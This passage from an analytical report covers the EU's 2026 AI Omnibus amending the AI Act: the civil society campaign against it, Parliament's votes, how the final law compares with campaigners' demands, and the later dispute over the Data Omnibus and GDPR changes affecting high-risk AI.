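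The workers could lose more if the speed software also measured how quickly each worker filled crates and reported the results to a manager. Monitoring workers' performance is a high-risk use under Annex III, and separate monitoring software would stay under the AI Act. Lawmakers did not make clear which rules apply when one system both controls a machine and monitors people. Under a literal reading of the new Article 2(2), only the machinery rules would apply, and the employer would be freed from the duty to tell workers about the monitoring.

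## April to July 2026: the call for rejection, the agreement and the final law

On 15 April 2026, 41 organisations asked Parliament, the Council and the Commission to reject the AI Omnibus "on grounds of procedure and substance". The trilogue broke down over product rules two weeks later, but negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May. Parliament and the Council approved it in June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. The final text included several things that campaigners had asked for, although others had wanted most of them too.

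### The letter of 15 April

In the letter, which EDRi published, the signatories complained that the Commission had gone far beyond technical changes without an impact assessment or adequate consultation. They objected that all three institutions wanted to end fundamental rights bodies' direct access to documents, and that Parliament's plan for Annex I would weaken protection from medical AI. They welcomed that Parliament and the Council had decided to keep the registration of self-exemptions, but wanted the full entry restored.

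The signatories hardly mentioned the delay, although rejecting the law would have cancelled it. They wrote that people would lack "adequate and timely protection", but did not discuss the new dates. Parliament and the governments had already chosen identical dates, so the signatories may have considered the point lost. They also did not mention the ban on nudifier apps, which would have failed with the rest of the law.

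Most of the signatories were digital rights, human rights and anti-racism groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Network Against Racism. The total slightly overstates how broad the support was, because EDRi signed alongside several of its own members, and Amnesty International alongside its Italian section. CDT Europe did not sign. Neither did BEUC, Equinet or the doctors' committee CPME, though those three had joined EDRi a week earlier in asking lawmakers to keep medical devices and toys under the AI Act.

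### Amendment or rejection

Negotiators have a reason to listen to opponents who ask for particular changes to a bill, because those opponents may support the result. But asking for changes also means accepting that some version will pass. Rejecting the bill would have kept the whole 2024 text, including the full register entry and the August 2026 starting date.

In a joint analysis in June, EDRi and eight other organisations also gave a reason for opposing the AI Omnibus that did not depend on any single provision. They argued that if lawmakers reopen safeguards whenever powerful actors complain, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". On this view, companies would have learned even from a much improved Omnibus to lobby against laws that have been adopted but do not yet apply.

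The groups pursued both aims, mostly in separate documents. The February letter concerned only the register, and the 8 April letter concerned only the product rules. The 15 April letter asked lawmakers both to restore the full register entry and to reject the law that would contain it. This makes sense if restoring the entry was a fallback. But the signatories named no version they could support, so negotiators could not win them over with a concession. Organisations such as BEUC and CPME were in a better position to bargain.

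Rejection never came close to a majority in Parliament, which had backed its own version by 569 votes to 45 in March. The campaigners' only realistic hope was that lawmakers would miss the August deadline. That looked possible for nine days after the talks failed on 28 April, but they had failed over how much to exempt industry, not over the campaigners' objections.

Rejection would also have protected people less than the signatories implied, because the duties would have started in August 2026 in many countries that had no authority ready to enforce them. But it would have prevented software launched between then and December 2027 from gaining a lasting exemption. This was probably the best argument for rejection, but the signatories did not use it in April.

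### From the agreement to the law

Negotiators reached the deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) explains that they promised the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it at first reading. Parliament's two lead committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

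The Council's promise covered only the agreed text. If the plenary had changed it, the negotiators would have had to start again less than two months before the deadline. Members therefore had little choice but to accept the deal, reject it or abstain. EDRi and its co-signatories urged them to vote no, and told sympathetic politicians not to present "limited damage control as victories". EDRi's accompanying article, *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), asked the Council to reject the agreement too.

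On 16 June Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles Parliament's roll-call votes, gives this breakdown:

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
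| ECR (national conservative) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ESN (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, but the campaigners gained little, as only 12 more members voted against. Among the Social Democrats and Greens, whom the digital rights groups had the best chance of persuading, 149 voted for the agreement and six against.

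Most of the lost votes came from right-wing members who abstained. Patriots, ECR and ESN accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, although their members on the lead committees had mostly supported Parliament's version in March. One likely reason is that the March text moved all 12 product groups out of Section A, while the final text moved only machinery. But the EPP had also wanted all 12 moved, and it still voted almost unanimously for the deal.

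Nationality also affected the vote. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained and seven voted in favour. In *AI Omnibus*, a report for the French news site Electron Libre, Szczepanski (2026) writes that the Patriots refused to support the compromise and that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the AI Omnibus moved faster than the Data Omnibus because lawmakers handled it separately to meet the August deadline.

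### The demands and the outcome

The table compares the campaign's main demands with the law. Not every group made every demand. Equinet and ENNHRI, for example, accepted in principle that more companies could use sensitive data to look for bias.

| Subject | What campaigners wanted | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Full entries for self-exempted systems | Entries remain, without the summary of grounds or the list of countries | Mostly met |
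| Delay | High-risk duties from August 2026 | December 2027 for Annex III, August 2028 for Annex I | Not met |
| Annex I | All 12 product groups stay in Section A | 11 stay, machinery moves to Section B | Mostly met |
| Article 77 | Fundamental rights bodies request documents directly from companies | Requests go through the market surveillance authority; powers under other laws remain | Mostly not met |
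| Sensitive data | Strict test, and no extension beyond providers of high-risk systems | Strict test, but for providers and deployers of all AI | Partly met |
| Small mid-caps | Duties that depend on risk, not company size | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines | Not met |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient AI literacy | Companies must support its development, with no guaranteed level | Partly met |
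| Impact assessments by deployers | A separate fundamental rights assessment | Assessment remains; deployers may refer to or copy from a data protection assessment | Mostly met |

Almost all of the campaigners' demands were to keep parts of the 2024 text, so they succeeded mainly in preventing losses. Many of them already considered the 2024 law too weak.

### Impact assessments by deployers

Some industry actors wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, according to ECNL, and there was a risk during the negotiations that an assessment under data protection law would in effect replace it. The two assessments overlap but serve different purposes.

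Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people whose data it uses and how it will reduce those risks. A fundamental rights impact assessment also covers harm that an AI system causes in ways other than by handling personal data.

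EDRi and its co-signatories acknowledged that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but wrote that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security. They also pointed out that harm can come from the automation itself, from the system's design or from non-personal data.

Suppose a public ambulance service buys software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The software understands callers with a stammer less well and tends to rank their calls too low. The two assessments would deal with the main questions as follows:

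| Question | Data protection assessment | Fundamental rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service need to record and analyse these calls? | Required | Not required |
| Could people with a stammer wait longer for an ambulance? | Should appear as a risk to callers, but easy to miss if the service thinks mainly about security | Required, as a specific harm to an affected group |
| How long and how often will the service use the software? | Not required in this form | Required |
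| How will dispatchers oversee the ranking? | Only if this is a measure against a risk | Required |
| What happens if the ranking harms someone, and how can people complain? | No complaint procedure required | Required |

In the 2024 text, lawmakers wrote that the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations, but did not explain how. Under the amended Article 27(4), if the data protection assessment already meets one of the obligations, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office must also allow for this in the questionnaire it is preparing for deployers.

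The ambulance service could therefore refer to any passage on callers with a stammer in its data protection assessment. It would still have to cover complaints in the new assessment if the earlier one did not address them. The law requires the deployer to cover everything in Article 27, and cross-references only spare it from writing the same thing twice. ECNL had recommended this approach in its guide to the assessments.

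The campaigners were more worried about what deployers would do in practice. EDRi and its co-signatories feared that some deployers would claim their data protection assessment covered everything and skip the rest. Liberties expected companies to treat narrower checks as sufficient, though it wrongly said cross-references were compulsory.

Their concern is reasonable because little would stop a careless deployer. A deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval before using the system. Article 99 sets no EU-wide fine for breaching Article 27, so the penalty will usually depend on national law. Much therefore depends on the AI Office's questionnaire, for which Article 27 sets no deadline. If the form has separate questions about each affected group and each kind of harm, an empty reference will be easy to spot. A single box for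 "see data protection assessment" would make it easier to take the shortcut that EDRi fears.

EDRi and its co-signatories go beyond the law when they say a fundamental rights assessment should consider power imbalances and working conditions, which Article 27 does not list. ECNL also contrasts fundamental rights assessments with data protection assessments, which it notes organisations do not publish. For public authorities the contrast is smaller than it sounds, because outside policing, migration and border control they must enter summaries of both in the EU database. Banks and insurers do not have to publish either.

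The assessment is also subject to the delay, so deployers do not have to carry one out until December 2027.

### How far the campaign caused the concessions

Four days after the agreement, ECNL wrote that civil society had stopped the plan to end the registration of self-exemptions. It added that Parliament and the Council had found total removal unacceptable. EDRi and its co-signatories claimed less, writing that civil society had pushed hard "together with many partners".

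The timing makes it hard to give the February letter much credit. The EU's data protection authorities published their opinion on 20 January, and the Cypriot Council presidency issued its first compromise text on 23 January, according to a timeline from Mondaq (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 26 January, in *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines*, that the text already contained a simplified registration duty. The sixty signatories published their letter 19 days after the compromise text.

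The data protection authorities probably did not cause the change on their own either, since the presidency's text came only three days after their opinion. Officials may have known in advance what the opinion would say, but governments had also begun to send their own views. Germany, for instance, submitted written comments on 16 January, according to a Council working paper from March.

Campaigners could still have influenced governments earlier, since 127 organisations had warned about secret self-exemptions in November. The February letter may also have helped in Parliament, which adopted its position only in March. By 1 April, Parliament and the Council had both rejected the deletion, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But lawmakers still chose a simplified entry, although campaigners had asked for the full one in February and again in April.

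Governments also deserve much of the credit for the strict test on sensitive data. The January compromise restored it for providers of high-risk systems, as Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports. A second compromise in February used nearly the same words as the final recital to apply the test to everyone else who would gain permission to use such data. Parliament's committees had wanted a weaker test for this second group. Digital rights groups had opposed giving this group permission at all, but neither Parliament nor the Council agreed.

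The campaign more plausibly made a difference to the duty to train staff. In February the Council's text still only encouraged companies to provide training. Parliament then restored a softened duty, which equality bodies and digital rights groups had asked for. But they were not alone, since the data protection authorities wanted to keep the original duty. Within the Council, Estonia suggested that public authorities should support companies' efforts instead of taking over the obligation. It argued that AI literacy was necessary for competitiveness, an argument campaigners did not usually make.

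Denmark's comments in the same working paper suggest why governments gave way on some points but not others. Denmark wrote that a "targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective". A government that mainly wanted the delay had good reason to drop a contested extra, such as ending the registration of self-exemptions, if the dispute could hold up the law. Campaigners probably made such extras easier to drop by making them controversial, but they could not do the same to the delay, because governments wanted it.

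Medical devices and toys fit this pattern. Doctors, hospitals and consumer groups campaigned to keep them in Section A, but the Council as a whole also opposed moving them, so the campaigners strengthened one side of a dispute between the Council and Parliament. They got almost nothing on small mid-caps, where they had no comparable support from the institutions.

### Opposing verdicts on the final law

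The institutions presented the law as a simplification that left the AI Act's substance unchanged. In its press release on the vote, the European Parliament wrote that the changes maintained "the law's main provisions and risk-based approach". The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) went further, promising that the Act would keep its benefits for society, safety and fundamental rights. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said the law would provide greater legal certainty, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the Council's announcement.

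Parliament's claim is mostly accurate for Annex III. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in 2028 must meet nearly the same requirements as under the 2024 text. The Commission's claim about benefits is harder to defend. People affected by high-risk systems will go without those benefits for 16 months, and for longer if the software was already on the market and stays exempt.

EDRi and its co-signatories called the law a rollback and a dangerous precedent. They were right that lawmakers had weakened several safeguards before anyone had tested them. But the EU had already postponed its sustainability rules in 2025, so the precedent was not entirely new. The signatories also mocked the Commission's claim that the changes would help "citizens", since the AI Act was never meant to regulate individuals' own use of AI. Lawmakers nevertheless repeated the claim in recital 41 of the final law.

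Liberties called the process "a defeat for the rule of law" because lawmakers had acted quickly and without an impact assessment or meaningful consultation. That description is too strong for a law passed by large majorities under the ordinary procedure, even if it was poorly prepared. Liberties also thought simpler technical documentation would lead providers to disclose less to the public, but that documentation goes to authorities and assessment bodies, and the public never had a right to see it.

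Much of industry was disappointed for the opposite reason. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, called the delay "the bare minimum" and the other improvements minimal. Its main example of a missed opportunity was not ending the registration of self-exemptions. This was a poor example, because ending it was the smallest saving in the Commission's estimate.

CCIA Europe also complained that companies would have almost no time to start marking AI-generated content by 2 August. That was true for new systems and for deployers that must label deepfakes, but providers of generative systems already on the market got until December.

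The Business Software Alliance (BSA), another trade association, had a better case. Its *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026) lists only two true simplifications, the delay and the exemption for machinery. The Commission's figures partly support this, since more than half of the maximum savings it promised depended on ending the duty to train staff, which lawmakers softened but did not remove.

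The industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery exemption "a major win" and said it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. But that figure is Kilian and colleagues' estimate of the total cost of complying with the AI Act, including costs that aren't duplicated.

Some of the dissatisfaction concerned the EU's wider simplification programme. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the programme too slow, costly and complicated. The complaint about slowness fits the AI Omnibus poorly, because it took just over seven months from proposal to adoption. But companies still face uncertainty. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its analysis of the May agreement,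 that the relief was temporary and the simplification limited.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo reached a similar conclusion in September, although unlike EDRi she believes the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. White & Case's advice to companies supports part of her argument, since the law firm told them that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

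Raposo is largely right about a company that launches a new Annex III system in 2028. Her description fits less well for a company that sells the same product in 2027, because that company may avoid the high-risk duties as long as it leaves the design essentially unchanged. A factory that buys a robot arm no longer has the AI Act's duties for deployers, and an equality body without separate national powers can no longer demand documents directly from a provider. Raposo wanted a simpler Act, and these changes do little to simplify it for most companies, but they are more than cosmetic for the people who relied on the old rules.

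## August to December 2026: the dispute moves to data protection law

Campaigners had warned that reopening the AI Act before its main rules applied would make it easier to reopen other digital laws. Four days after the May agreement, ECNL called the AI Omnibus a "worrying precedent" and the Data Omnibus, which covers data, privacy and cybersecurity law, a bigger threat. By the autumn, most of the argument had moved to the Data Omnibus, which matters for high-risk AI because parts of the AI Act depend on terms from the GDPR.

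### How the GDPR helps decide which AI is high-risk

ECNL's main concern was the definition of personal data. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and that definition covers only personal data.
2. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so its provider cannot exempt it.
3. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it.
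4. A provider that receives only coded data could then claim that its system uses no personal data, profiles nobody and can therefore be exempt.

ECNL called this "an easy escape route from AI Act obligations altogether". That is an overstatement, because a system that does no profiling must still meet the other conditions for an exemption, including posing no significant risk. A tool that automatically rejects loan applicants would fail the risk condition whatever data it used. The argument matters for borderline tools, where the profiling rule is the only clear obstacle to an exemption.

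ECNL also wrote that the narrower definition contradicts decades of case law, but the most recent ruling gives the Commission some support. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the proposal codifies that ruling, *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025. The EU's Court of Justice rejected treating pseudonymised (coded) data as personal data "in all cases and for every person".

### An example: coded records from a warehouse

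Suppose a company sells software to help warehouse managers prepare for annual staff reviews. The software uses scanner records to calculate how quickly each of 400 workers fills orders, and flags those who have fallen behind. The warehouse replaces the workers' names with codes before it uploads the records, and keeps the list that matches codes to names. The software company wants to exempt the system, arguing that it only does preparatory work for the manager's own assessment.

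| Question | GDPR as it stands | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the records personal data for the warehouse? | Yes, it holds the list of names | Yes | Yes |
| Are they personal data for the software company? | Possibly not, after the 2025 judgment | No, if it cannot reasonably identify the workers | Same definition as now, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
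| Can the company claim that its system does no profiling? | It can try | It has a stronger argument | It can try |

Even under the Commission's proposal, the company's claim could be challenged. The company may not know who worker 217 is, but the manager does, and will see the flag before deciding that worker's pay. The AI Act's rule concerns what the system does, so an authority could consider how the warehouse uses the results. The same applies to most high-risk systems, because somebody has to connect the result to a particular person before it can affect their job, loan or benefits.

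The practical risk is greater than the legal one, because the company classifies its own system. A narrower definition would give it a plausible reason for classifying the system wrongly. An authority would have to argue about two laws before it could make the company comply, and would find it harder to show that the misclassification was deliberate.

### What remains of the narrower definition

The national governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's new definition and kept the existing one, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They also want to introduce standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

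Rudl (2026) is more sceptical in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. He writes that the definition stays the same only on the surface, because the governments want the new pseudonymisation rules to make AI training easier. The European Data Protection Board would give technical and legal advice so that companies apply the rules consistently. A lot would depend on that advice, but the board has so far opposed weaker safeguards, so it is unlikely to create loopholes.

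The narrower definition therefore remains in the Commission's proposal but not in the Council's position. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. Anna Ströbele Romero wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart, in an article of 6 October listed in *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's collection on the subject. Even if the current definition stays, the software company in the example can rely on the 2025 judgment, which interpreted the existing law.

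Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though not all for the same reasons. Stieffatre reported in *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* that, soon after the Commission made its proposal, Austria and Estonia were among the countries that saw no need to amend the GDPR, while Germany favoured amending it. In October, Germany objected to parts of the new cookie rules and, according to Rudl's government sources, would have liked an impact assessment first. Campaigners had also criticised the lack of an impact assessment for the AI Omnibus, which Germany had wanted to go further.

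### noyb's criticism and the case for the new rule

The governments kept the Commission's proposed provision on AI, now called Article 88bis. It would confirm that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interest". This existing GDPR ground lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

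On 21 September, the privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, attacked a leaked draft by the Irish Council presidency. noyb's *KI* (2026) describes the draft as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argued that under the draft, companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case, and could use data from people who had never been their customers. It also published German proposals to limit people's rights to be informed and to have false data corrected when AI companies use their data.

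noyb pointed out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. That is a reason to examine the draft closely, but the idea came from the Commission, months before Ireland took over the presidency.

After the October agreement, noyb's *AI* (2026) repeated the criticism. The Council had added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to comply with the GDPR, but noyb noted that both would apply anyway. noyb also wrote that the Council had acted "with the support of Germany", which is misleading on its own because Germany voted against the position as a whole.

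Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, and that the new article would settle a legal dispute over this practice in their favour. According to Rudl, the legal basis would remain Article 6 of the GDPR, which includes the balancing of interests. The claim by noyb that companies could do "basically anything" is an exaggeration if they still have to do that balancing, but a person who objects will have a much weaker case if, as noyb believes, the new article creates a presumption in the companies' favour.

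The Commission's main reason is legal certainty. Its *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* presents the two omnibuses as "a clear path for developing responsible AI in Europe", including with personal data. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the Council's position would simplify the rules while maintaining high standards for privacy and citizens' rights. Some businesses wanted more simplification, and the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from it.

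Article 88bis would change the data that companies may use for high-risk AI, but not their duties when using it. A company that trained a credit-scoring system on old customer records would still have to check those records for gaps and bias once the AI Act's duties apply. The German proposals would affect borrowers more directly, by making it harder for them to discover and correct false information about them that a lender's system had learned from.

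The Commission also proposed letting AI developers keep sensitive data in their training sets if removing it would take disproportionate effort. This exception, in the Data Omnibus, would cover data that a developer never needed but cannot easily remove. The AI Act separately lets developers use sensitive data to find bias, but the final AI Omnibus limits this to what is strictly necessary. A developer might therefore keep people's health data under the Data Omnibus's weaker test even if it could not justify collecting the same data to look for bias.

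### The trade union study

On 17 November, netzpolitik.org published an article by Muna Turki about a European Trade Union Institute study of the possible consequences of the Commission's proposal. The Commission had not done a full impact assessment of the proposal. According to the summary in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the study concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The article's headline warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover.

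This is a forecast about a law that has not yet been passed, and it comes from an institute with close ties to trade unions. But the concern has a basis in experience, since Uber drivers have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights as workers. Under the Commission's proposal, as Rijo describes it, a company could refuse a request it considers abusive, or charge for it.

The warehouse worker from the example might ask for her scanner records to challenge a poor review. Her employer could call this an abuse of data protection law, arguing that her real aim is to win a pay dispute. If the final law let the employer refuse her request on that ground, she would lose a source of evidence that the AI Act does not replace, because its right to an explanation does not cover the underlying records.

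The study assesses the Commission's proposal and does not specifically address the Council's later changes, so some of its criticism may no longer apply. The clearest example is its criticism of the narrower definition of personal data. If the scanner records did not count as personal data for the software company, the worker could not demand them from the company, although she could still ask her employer.

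### The coalition statement of 19 November

One year after the Commission published both proposals, a coalition appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification. The French human rights league LDH signed the appeal and published it as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The signatories include civil society organisations, consumer associations, trade unions, academics, companies and individuals.

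The coalition says the Data Omnibus would considerably weaken the rights to data protection and confidential communications. It rejects the "data race for AI" as a pretext for weaker rules. It also argues that changing well-established legal concepts would make the law more complex and less certain. Companies had used much the same argument to ask for a delay to the AI Act, and the coalition is now using it to dispute that the changes would simplify the law.

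In March, campaigners and public bodies were mainly trying to save particular parts of the AI Act. Equinet and ENNHRI, for instance, wanted to keep the full register and the original starting date. By November the AI Omnibus was law, and the coalition's appeal concerned the data rules still under negotiation. The appeal's defence of established concepts could still help protect the AI Act's profiling rule. The Council has already kept the old definition of personal data, so the signatories most need to persuade Parliament on this point.

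The presence of companies also distinguishes this coalition from the one that opposed both omnibuses in November 2025. A version of that earlier statement from Amnesty International and its partners has 133 signatories, compared with 127 on another version. That version with 133 is probably the source of the "over 133" in Amnesty's April letter, which is a simpler explanation than adding the signatories of the July 2025 letter.

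### Was the AI Omnibus a precedent?

The Data Omnibus is weak evidence that it was. The Commission proposed it on the same day as the AI Omnibus, so the AI Omnibus's success cannot have prompted it. The Council also worked on the two laws in parallel. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that it had a compromise on the GDPR by 20 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) explains a fourth version, prepared for a meeting on 15 June, the day before Parliament approved the AI Omnibus. If anything, the governments have been more cautious about the GDPR than about the AI Act, since they rejected the Commission's most far-reaching proposed change to the GDPR.

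Medical devices are a more serious test. Lawmakers kept them in Section A of Annex I in May, but the Commission had also proposed a reform of medical device law in December 2025. In September 2026 the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take devices out of the AI Act. Parliament's health committee then largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband criticised the committee's text for reducing independent testing and allowing exemptions from the AI Act.

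TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest, but its warning should still worry the doctors and hospitals that campaigned to keep medical devices in Section A. If the devices move to Section B, a hospital that uses AI to look for skin cancer could lose its duties under the AI Act before they apply. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). It would then still have to agree with the Council.

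This reform also predates the adoption of the AI Omnibus, so it does not prove that one change led to the next, but it supports EDRi's broader complaint that companies get another chance to weaken rules after lawmakers have settled them. Here, however, that chance comes through a separate law, negotiated partly by different committees, and campaigners have to win the same argument again.

EDRi had also predicted, in *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), that the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of digital law, would become a plan for more deregulation. The Commission had not yet published either omnibus. It has since confirmed the general direction. In November 2026 it wrote that Virkkunen intends to pursue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), it promises to look for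 ways to simplify digital rules. Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed this promise in *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*.

Neither statement commits the Commission to amending the high-risk rules again. The work programme also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents" among the EU's threats, alongside Russian attacks and extreme drought. That would make a further weakening of the AI Act harder to defend. But critics such as Raposo, who think the AI Omnibus left the Act too demanding, still want a more thorough revision.
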